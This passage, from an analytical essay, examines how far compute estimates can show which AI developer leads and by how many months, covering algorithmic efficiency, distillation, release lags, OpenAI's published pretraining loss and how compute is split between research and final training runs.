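The compute-based lead is even longer because the two models were released at different times. The formula implies that OpenAI had R1's amount of compute 17 months before it released o1-preview. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1-preview, which makes the lead 21 months.

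Uncertainty about o1's compute could in principle explain the mismatch. If the o1 figure has the margin of error of a Speculative estimate and the R1 figure has that of a Confident one, the 17 months could be off by 27 months in either direction. The formula would match the four months between the releases if o1 had used only about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. But if o1's post-training used more compute than Epoch AI assumed, the mismatch is larger.

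OpenAI almost certainly had a lead of well over a year in training compute, even if the o1 figure is wrong. It released GPT-4 in March 2023, 22 months before R1, and GPT-4's estimated training compute is about five times R1's. GPT-4 would have used as little compute as R1 only if the chips described in the leaked data had run at about 6% of their peak speed, which is far below the usual range.

A release lag can't explain much of the mismatch either. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. But for a 17-month lead to appear as a four-month gap between releases, OpenAI would have had to hold o1 for 13 months longer than DeepSeek held R1. It would then have finished o1 by August 2023, nine months before it released GPT-4o, the model o1 was supposedly built on.

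### Where the conversion is still useful

The formula can still show which side had more compute when the gap is large. With two Confident estimates, a ratio of about 5 is enough to put the whole 90% interval on one side of zero. With one Confident and one Speculative estimate, the ratio has to be about 37. Ranking two developers takes less precision than measuring the gap between them. Other evidence can also help with the ranking, as OpenAI's larger funding did when Epoch AI ranked it above Anthropic.

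Changes over time are also easier to measure than the size of a lead. If an analyst always overestimates the follower's compute threefold, the lead will come out 8 months too short at fivefold annual growth, but the change from one year to the next will be right, as long as the method stays the same. Epoch AI's fleet estimates put OpenAI at 1.8 times Anthropic's compute at the end of 2024 and 1.5 times at the end of 2025. At fourfold annual growth, this implies that Anthropic gained about two months, but the method for Anthropic changed between the two years. Using annual spending for both companies in both years gives ratios of 2.7 and 2.4, and a gain of about one month.

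A consistent series of compute estimates can therefore help explain why a release-based lead changes. Suppose the lead shrinks from seven months to four over two years, while the compute ratio stays at ten and the leader's compute keeps growing at the same rate. The follower didn't catch up by acquiring more hardware relative to the leader, so either the leader has started holding its models back for longer, or the follower's compute now yields more capability, relative to the leader's, than it used to.

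## How algorithmic efficiency weakens the inference

Converting a compute gap into months assumes that an operation yields the same amount of capability regardless of who performs it or when. But developers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with fewer operations, and at any one time some get more capability from the same compute than others do. These savings can come from better training data as well as better algorithms, which is why Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the usual term, "algorithmic progress", a bit of a misnomer. Here, "algorithmic efficiency" covers both.

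Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, takes these differences into account. Using it adds two terms to the formula for a lead:

months of lead = 12 × ln(compute ratio ÷ follower's relative efficiency) ÷ ln(annual compute growth × annual efficiency growth)

The follower's relative efficiency is its algorithmic efficiency divided by the leader's on the same date. Both growth factors are the leader's.

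Suppose the leader has ten times as much compute as the follower, and its compute grows fivefold a year. Compute alone implies a lead of about 17 months. If the leader's algorithmic efficiency also grows threefold a year, its effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and the implied lead is about 10 months. Ten months ago, the leader had about a quarter of its present compute and its methods were about 2.5 times less efficient, which together account for the tenfold gap. If the follower's methods are also three times as efficient as the leader's, the gap in effective compute is only 3.3-fold, and the lead is about 5 months.

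The table gives the lead in months for a tenfold compute gap when compute grows fivefold a year.

| Annual efficiency growth | Follower half as efficient | Equally efficient | Follower 3× as efficient | Follower 10× as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3 | 17.2 | 9.0 | 0 |
| 3× | 13.3 | 10.2 | 5.3 | 0 |
| 10× | 9.2 | 7.1 | 3.7 | 0 |

Algorithmic progress that all developers share shortens the lead but doesn't change who is ahead. The order can change if some developers have more efficient algorithms than others. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be ahead if its algorithms were more than ten times as efficient.

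Gaps of that size do occur between individual models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 both came out in February 2025. On the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Claude scores 2.22 when it reasons at length and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, although GPT-4.5 used about 12 times as much training compute by the central estimates. Even if Claude's training compute was at the top of Epoch AI's range, GPT-4.5 would have used more than twice as much.

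Faster growth also shrinks the error margins. With two Confident compute estimates, the margin is ±12 months at fivefold growth and ±7 months at 15-fold growth. But the formula also includes relative efficiency, which is uncertain too. If an analyst knows it only to within a factor of 3, the ±7 months rises to about ±8.

### How fast efficiency grows

Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows vary widely. Epoch AI finds that the training compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper, gave an interval of about 2 to 22 months for the doubling time of efficiency. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, used capability scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks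 and found rates that were higher than those in earlier work but broadly consistent with them.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025, trained their own small models on combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44, or 1.9-fold a year.

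That rate is probably too low for frontier developers. The experiment used only public methods, and Grok 4's training run was about 50 million times larger. Patel and Han doubt that their results carry over. Careful data selection may matter less for a large model, which has room for lower-quality material. Much of the work on recipes also went into making large runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits.

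| Evidence | Annual efficiency growth | Lead for a tenfold compute gap |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, slow end | 1.5× | 14 months |
| Patel and Han, small models and public methods | 1.9× | 12 months |
| Example used above | 3× | 10 months |
| High end of Epoch AI's range | 10× | 7 months |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fast end | 64× | 5 months |

The lead changes by only about five months between 1.9-fold and tenfold growth, a range that covers most of the evidence. A mistake about relative efficiency can do more damage than one about shared progress, because it can turn a lead into a deficit.

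### How much developers differ

The largest study of such differences is Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their regression splits the score into four parts:

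ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = compute effect + period effect + developer effect + model effect

A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the left-hand side, enough to raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. Every other effect can then be expressed as the increase in compute that would produce the same change. The period effect, which captures progress shared by all developers, was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute between early 2023 and late 2024. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so the shared gain was roughly 3.5-fold a year. On a test of hard mathematics, the total shared gain between the same two periods was 11-fold.

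The developer effects are larger. Mertens and colleagues compare ten major developers with a group of small ones, and find that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as the small developers did, while Microsoft got about 61 times. They count high-quality datasets and teacher models as part of a developer's technique, so some of this advantage may come from distillation.

Knowing a model's developer is not enough to estimate its efficiency closely. Among the major developers, even after the regression accounts for compute, date and company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th. The residuals behind this figure also include any errors in the compute estimates. If an analyst estimates a model's compute at five times its true value, the model will appear about five times less efficient than it is.

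The paper nevertheless concludes that compute determines which developers are at the frontier. The best model in the first period it studied was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last was GPT-4.5. Compute explains 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, and growth in compute alone could account for all of the improvement between them. Efficiency matters much more for small models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a low fixed score fell 50-fold.

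The finding about the frontier is weaker than it sounds because Llama 2 70B was not at the frontier in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, with about 25 times as much estimated training compute. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the central estimates of training compute rise about 11-fold, not much more than the 7.5-fold shared gain in efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, training compute therefore accounts for only a little over half of the growth in effective compute.

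The paper's training-compute figure for GPT-4.5 may also be too high. The paper reports that the top models' training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold. If that rise starts from Llama 2 70B, the figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly 18 times the central estimate from hardware evidence. An overestimate would make GPT-4.5 look inefficient, and the regression ranks it as inefficient for an OpenAI model.

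Measuring a lead also means comparing two developers on the same date, when the gap in their compute is far smaller than the growth in compute over two years. On a logarithmic scale, a threefold difference in efficiency equals 13% of a 5,000-fold rise in compute but 48% of a tenfold gap between developers. Compute can therefore be a poor guide to which of two rivals is ahead, even if it explains most of the industry's progress over time.

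### Gains that grow with scale

The formula treats relative efficiency as one number, but some improvements raise efficiency more in large training runs. The LessWrong post *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports experiments on algorithms from 2012 to 2023 in which the efficiency gains grew as training compute increased.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to show how measured efficiency gains can depend on training scale. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, the new methods are 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company used the new methods with only 10^25 FLOP, and the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, the measured gain would be only 2.5-fold.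 Davidson guesses that companies use the first calculation, and that rumors of tenfold yearly gains come from it.

The right figure is 2.5 for a follower that copies the new methods with a third of the leader's compute. The follower would gain less from those methods than the leader does, so the gap in effective compute would be wider than the gap in chips. In another of Davidson's invented examples, an algorithm gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP and a fourfold gain at 10^25. If the gain rises steadily, a leader with ten times the follower's compute gets about 1.3 times as much benefit. At 15-fold annual growth, that adds about a month to its lead. Several such algorithms could add more.

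Mertens and colleagues found some sign that developers of larger models are less efficient, but the result was not statistically significant. Small developers can repeat experiments cheaply, which could offset the advantage of scale.

### How a follower could gain more than a leader

Epoch AI examined whether developers with a tenth of a leader's compute could make up the difference. A tenfold gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Only an advantage that the leader doesn't share would narrow the gap, because if both sides become three times as efficient, the gap in effective compute is still tenfold.

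Epoch AI expects no net gain for followers from their own inventions and thinks leaders probably innovate faster. Testing ideas takes compute, which leaders have more of, and leaders can also pay researchers more. Epoch AI puts early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at about twice DeepSeek's after adjusting for purchasing power. OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. A follower could still innovate faster than the leader. DeepSeek has produced notable new methods, and a shortage of chips gives researchers a reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of compute. A leader with a very expensive run at stake may prefer methods it already knows.

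Reproducing an AI system takes fewer resources than inventing it. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, even though DeepMind had published limited information. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute.

But copying takes time, and even a follower that understood the leader's methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run. At 15-fold annual growth, the leader's effective compute would double in those three months. Leaders also copy followers, particularly those that publish their models. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has evidently not eliminated their research costs. Epoch AI doubts that the net gain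 from copying is anywhere near tenfold, but gives no estimate.

The evidence is strongest for distillation. When DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on outputs from R1, the models reached a given score on GPQA's science questions with several times less pre-training compute than usual, and on a mathematics test with orders of magnitude less. The saving is smaller when a model has to be good at many things. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the tokens, but distillation was only part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving.

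Distillation also takes little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

Smaller models distilled from R1 lose more of its performance, and they lose more on some benchmarks than on others. R1 scored 97.3% on the mathematics test and 71.5% on GPQA. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% and 62.1%. One with 1.5 billion scored 83.9% in mathematics but only 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing would score 25%. Distilled models may therefore look closer to the leader on popular benchmarks than they are in general use. A follower still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get reasoning that works across many kinds of task.

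Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it, and that all three routes together probably don't close it either. At 15-fold annual growth, a threefold gain from distillation would leave a lead of 5 months, and a sixfold gain would leave about 2.

### Could the gains cover a tenfold gap?

Epoch AI concedes that its evidence is limited and that a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could overturn its conclusion. There are reasons to doubt the conclusion even without such a breakthrough.

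Efficiency gains multiply, so three independent 2.2-fold gains would be enough to cover a tenfold gap, though Epoch AI mostly asks whether each route could cover it alone. Even if followers have no edge in invention, as Epoch AI believes, a fivefold gain from distillation and a twofold gain from copying would also be enough. Multiplying these two gives an upper limit because they may overlap: a follower that distills a model's reasoning gains less from working out how the leader trained it.

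Observed efficiency differences of 61-fold between developers and 41-fold among models are well above the tenfold a follower would need. But many of those models are small, and DeepSeek's factor of 2.3, measured against small developers, is below most of the other major developers' factors. That doesn't suggest that DeepSeek's own methods could offset a tenfold shortage of chips. Comparing R1 with o1 suggests a larger advantage. If R1 really matched o1 four months later with a tenth of the compute, shared progress at threefold a year would explain a factor of about 1.4. The remaining factor of about seven would be DeepSeek's advantage over OpenAI, including anything it learned from OpenAI's models.

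Epoch AI's conclusion seems right for general ability at the frontier, where followers have to match the leader across all skills. It is much less reliable for a single skill such as mathematics.

A follower can't get ahead through copying or distillation, because both start from something the leader has already built, and usually released. The gap between release dates can therefore leave out the time the leader held its model before releasing it. Suppose a follower always publishes an equally good model four months after the leader's release, because it needs that long to collect the outputs, train on them and test the result. It finishes its model a month before publishing. If the leader releases its model immediately, its true lead, measured between the dates the two models were finished, is three months. If it holds the model for six months first, its true lead is nine months. The release-based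 lead is four months in both cases.

A difference in efficiency and a difference in release lag can produce the same measurements. Suppose the leader uses ten times as much training compute as the follower, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and release dates put the leader five months ahead. If their release lags are equal, the follower must be about three times as efficient as the leader, but if they are equally efficient, the leader must be holding its models about five months longer before release than the follower does. To detect a three-month difference in release lag, an analyst would need to know relative efficiency to within a factor of 2, even with perfect data on compute.

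Algorithmic efficiency is easier to assess for open-weight developers than for the leader, because anyone can examine open-weight models and sometimes how they were made.

### Efficiency gains that a leader keeps secret

A leader that finds a better training method has a strong incentive to keep it private, and may not change how many chips it buys. At 15-fold annual growth in effective compute, each time the leader secretly doubles its efficiency relative to its rivals, its lead grows by about three months.

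Faster efficiency growth by the leader can affect the backward and forward gaps quite differently. Suppose the leader keeps a tenfold compute advantage while both sides' compute grows fivefold a year and their efficiency threefold, which makes the lead 10.2 months in both directions. Then the leader's efficiency grows tenfold in a single year while the follower's still grows threefold, and the gap in effective compute widens to 33-fold. The backward gap rises only to 10.8 months, because the leader's faster growth took it across the wider gap in nearly the same time. But the follower, at its old pace, now needs 15.5 months to reach the leader's present level. An outsider with perfect chip data and the old growth rates would still calculate 10.2 months for both.

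Even auditors with access to a company may be unable to publish what they learn. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redactions are decent evidence that Anthropic has knowledge it considers valuable to rivals, but they don't show how much compute that knowledge saves.

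METR published the overall trend in scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. The scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI assistance probably drove much of the gain but had no decisive evidence.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI's rate of capability improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not double until late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later. If so, the apparent secret advantage was Anthropic catching up on one technique, and the speed-up should not continue indefinitely.

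A company can also accumulate algorithmic improvements before using them. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider what would happen if developers agreed to limit their base models but kept doing research. Unused improvements could leak or be stolen, which would help rivals, or a developer could apply them all at once and jump ahead. Neither chip counts nor released models would reveal these improvements in advance.

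### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published rare direct evidence of how its training had improved. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models, which have gone through pre-training but not post-training. Pachocki acknowledged that releasing the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but judged shared safety measures more urgent.

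Loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to the fourth. Repeating this for every token gives

loss = −average of ln(probability assigned to the correct next token)

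On a test set drawn from OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (lower is better), according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Across the three models, the geometric average of the probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%.

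The improvement was very uneven. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) describes the chart as almost flat for nearly three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Loss starts falling again with GPT-5.3 and is much lower by GPT-6.2.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and a third colleague at METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model that also appears on the chart. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

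Scaling laws make such a break surprising. Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that training loss falls as a power law in compute, so each doubling of compute cuts the loss by about the same percentage. For loss to fall about seven times as fast, the logarithm of effective compute must therefore grow about seven times as fast. If the effective compute behind OpenAI's base models had been growing fivefold a year until 2026, it would have had to grow about 90,000-fold a year afterwards, which is impossible.

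The numbers make more sense if the years before 2026, rather than the years after, are treated as unusual. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year after the break, as in the earlier example, it grew only about 1.5-fold a year before it, even though OpenAI was adding chips much faster than that.

This fits the argument by LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. OpenAI's president described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. OpenAI could then have applied the accumulated improvements and its existing compute in several quick steps. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat but doesn't claim that it is certainly true. This explanation doesn't require a sudden change in how fast researchers make discoveries.

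The measurements have weaknesses too. OpenAI changed the way its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. There was also little test data. METR plotted the models by release date, so any change in release lag would affect the trend, but the lag can't explain much of the break. If OpenAI had held back the first model after the break two months longer than it held back GPT-6.2, the nine months between their releases would represent 11 months of work, and the acceleration would still be nearly sixfold.

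Techkoll reports that neither of two general capability measures, the ECI and METR's own index, began improving faster when loss did. METR hypothesizes that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning, and that this skill can raise benchmark scores while the base model barely changes. There is good evidence that loss misses something important. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At the recent frontier pace of 14 ECI points a year, that difference equals about 19 months of progress.

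Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years. The companies used different test data, so the gap between their curves does not measure a lead.

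### What an outsider watching only chips would have missed

OpenAI's reported power capacity grew more than ninefold between late 2023 and the end of 2025, but its base models did not improve steadily over those two years, and a break came in February 2026. From the capacity growth alone, an outsider would have expected steady improvement and would have had no reason to expect the break.

The outsider would have predicted overall capability more accurately, since it kept rising while pretraining loss was nearly flat. OpenAI's gains were coming from post-training and reasoning, which also use chips. Anyone who judged OpenAI by its base models would have concluded that it had stalled while its reasoning models were taking the lead.

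The break matters more for converting a gap into months. Suppose a rival's base model trailed OpenAI's by 0.05 on the same test. That gap equals 27 months of progress at OpenAI's pace before 2026, but less than four months at its pace since February. Data on the chips in use at the end of 2025 would not have helped predict which rate would apply a few months later.

An outsider tracking chips would also have missed the unreleased model. OpenAI's chart places it a further step below GPT-6.2, so in November 2026 the company already had a better base model than any it had released. The chart is direct evidence of a capability that release dates don't yet reflect, although a base model needs post-training before its abilities can be compared with those of a finished model.

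Published losses could eventually be a better check on release dates than chips are, because a developer can measure loss as soon as pre-training ends. Companies would have to use the same test data and report the date each run finished. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble a shared dataset fairly easily, but they warn that companies could manipulate the result. For example, a capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity.

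Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training FLOP. Such a chart would show how much of the improvement since February came from larger runs and how much from better methods. OpenAI reported the losses but not the compute, so outsiders can't separate the two.

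## When more compute does not mean a better model

Two developers with equally good methods and equal numbers of chips can still end up with models of different quality, because most of the chips never work on a model that comes out. A developer first divides its compute between serving users and R&D. It then divides the R&D compute between experiments and the final training runs of the models it releases:

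final-run compute = total compute × R&D share × final-run share

Suppose one developer has 1.5 times as many chips as its rival but uses only half of them for R&D, with 10% of that half going to final training runs and the rest to experiments. The rival uses 70% of its chips for R&D, with 20% of that share going to final runs and the rest to experiments. The rival's final runs then get almost twice as much compute. The rival's model may still be worse, because the larger developer uses about 1.2 times as much compute for experiments and may have learned more about how to train.

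### Research and serving users

Epoch AI reconstructed OpenAI's 2024 spending from press reports about documents that the company showed investors that September. The reported figures were $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for serving users and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. That brought R&D, which includes both training and research compute, to $5 billion, or 74% of the total.

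According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 was split about evenly between R&D and other uses. The company's chip fleet grew about 4.5-fold that year, but the part used for R&D grew only about threefold, if spending is a fair guide to how the chips were used.

Anthropic could have had as much R&D compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025 if it used a larger share of its total for R&D. Assuming OpenAI used half of its 1.74 million H100e for R&D, or about 870,000, Anthropic would have matched it by using 73% of its own 1.19 million. Most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training, but the exact share isn't public.

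Serving users also limits how large a final run can be. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a 10^27 FLOP run would probably have occupied about half of them for three months. By one estimate, serving users takes 44% of OpenAI's compute. That would have left about 6% for all the company's experiments during the run, and Josh You called such a run "pretty irresponsible".

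It is also getting harder to separate compute used for research from compute used to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently been doubling roughly every month. Writing code for a researcher takes the same kind of computing as answering a customer, so an analyst who counts all of it as serving customers will underestimate the compute used for R&D.

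### How much goes into final runs

Denain and Wu compared three companies. The last column of the table multiplies their shares by the spending figures.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Final-run spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
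| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. To estimate how much went to final training runs, Denain and Wu took the estimated FLOP for each released model, converted it to chip-hours, and multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for price, utilization and any missing FLOP figures. Each time, they used the same price and utilization for all the models, because market conditions affect every run alike. If they had drawn separate values for each model, the errors would have partly canceled and the results would have looked too precise.

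Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5's final training run directly from the size of the cluster and the length of the run. Using the middle values for both, the cost comes to about $390 million, or four-fifths of what OpenAI spent on final training runs. The rest went to models such as GPT-4o, the first reasoning models and the video generator Sora Turbo.

The rest of the R&D money, which was about 90% of the total at OpenAI, paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of ideas before a large run, and models the companies never released. These experiments improve the final run. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that developers need them to be sure their algorithms are right before committing to a long and costly run.

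These shares are imprecise. If OpenAI was spreading its research costs over four years instead of two, its R&D spending comes to $7 billion and the final-run share falls to 7%. MiniMax's high share depends heavily on its video model Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share is 12.2%, though that is too low because its R&D total still includes research on those models. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers only computing services bought from others, so its true share is probably below 12.3%.

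Shares of spending also differ from shares of FLOP because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. If final runs reached 35% utilization and everything else 15%, OpenAI's final runs would account for about 20% of its R&D FLOP but 9.6% of the spending.

Denain and Wu considered whether followers put a larger share of their compute into final runs because they can skip experiments that the leaders have already done. MiniMax fits that explanation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether it is right. Still, a difference in shares as large as the one Denain and Wu found would greatly affect the measured lead. OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax on R&D compute but only 15 times as much on final runs. If compute grows fivefold a year, the first ratio corresponds to a lead of 27 months and the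 second to a lead of 20 months.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

A larger final run can also produce a worse model. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing. You believes that OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5 followed in August and was clearly better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. But Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, though the exact figures are uncertain.

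Post-training explains how this was possible. In an example from Epoch AI, a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. Tripling pre-training would cost another $400 million, while tripling post-training would cost only another $4 million. With the reasoning methods that developers found around September 2024, the extra $4 million would improve the model at least as much as the extra $400 million. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In the example, pre-training would then cost $20 million and post-training would still cost $2 million, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million, or about a ninth.

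The tenfold figure is rough because it comes from limited data and varies by benchmark. It also leaves out the experiments that developers needed to make the methods work. OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on track to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run used less.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training to GPT-4.5 or a larger model, but Epoch AI thinks it didn't have time. Reasoning post-training is slower and more expensive with a large model, and the tasks for it take time to design and collect. OpenAI also had reason to hurry, since Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI is unsure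 how much this affected the decision, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

Like OpenAI, other companies trained their best models with less compute than the trend would suggest. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Fivefold annual growth over the same period would have meant a 56-fold increase. The largest training runs grew at about that pace, but some, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, produced models that were not clearly better than smaller rivals.

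### Ranking developers by compute in August 2025

In August 2025, ranking developers by their largest known training run would have put xAI first. Its Grok 4, released in July, was trained with an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, compared with about 2.3 × 10^26 for GPT-4.5, based on hardware evidence, and 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4. If training compute grew fivefold a year, xAI would have been about six months ahead of OpenAI. Using Epoch AI's much lower mid-2025 figure for GPT-4.5 would also have put OpenAI behind Anthropic.

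OpenAI led on capability scores. GPT-5 set a record of 150 on the ECI on August 7. The previous record in Epoch AI's list was 147.5, set by another OpenAI model released on June 10. Grok 4 came out between the two and never held the record. Transformer reports a suspicion that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements its rivals had made. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University thought xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result.

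Using each company's newest flagship would have made the ranking even less accurate, because GPT-5's smaller training run would have made OpenAI appear to go backwards. If GPT-5 had used a tenth of GPT-4.5's compute, the conversion formula would have moved OpenAI back 17 months on the day that GPT-5's release put it in the lead.

Ranking developers by their total compute would have worked better. At the end of 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the most, with totals too close to rank one above the other, and xAI had the least of the five large American developers. Total compute includes what developers use for the experiments behind a good training recipe, and OpenAI's total kept growing when the compute for its final training run shrank. But this ranking would also have placed Meta third, and its models did not match that rank.

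### What is known about GPT-6

In September 2025, Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Post-training was growing so fast that it would soon take up much of the training budget, and tripling it would then add substantially to the total. OpenAI was also adding chips quickly while its training runs stayed small, so it had plenty of chips for a bigger run. Epoch AI acknowledged that shortages of good pre-training data and reinforcement learning tasks might be harder to overcome than it expected.

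GPT-6 Astra topped the ECI in September 2026, but there appears to be no public estimate of its training compute, so nobody outside OpenAI can confirm whether the forecast came true. It probably did, since GPT-4.5's cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s would have been only 2–6% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since February 2026 also suggests that the company has returned to improving its base models, though better methods could account for some of that fall.

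You's forecast was also that no new pre-training run would reach 10^27 FLOP before 2027. He estimated that such a run needs at least 200,000 GPUs. That was 40% of OpenAI's supply at the start of 2025, but would be about 11% of its end-2025 fleet if the GPUs were H100s. A LessWrong calculation that puts OpenAI's Spud at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP would contradict his forecast, but its author assumed the amount of power OpenAI used.

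### Compute and capability at five American developers

If fleets are a better guide than final runs, the five developers' compute at the end of 2025 should help predict how capable their 2026 models are. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give ECI scores as of October 23. The table converts each compute gap into months at OpenAI's growth rate of 4.5-fold a year, and each score gap into months at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year.

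| Developer | Compute, end of 2025 | Months behind OpenAI in compute | Best ECI score, October 2026 | Months behind the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | 0 | 169 (GPT-6 Astra) | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 0.8 | 166 (Gemini 4 Argon) | 2.6 |
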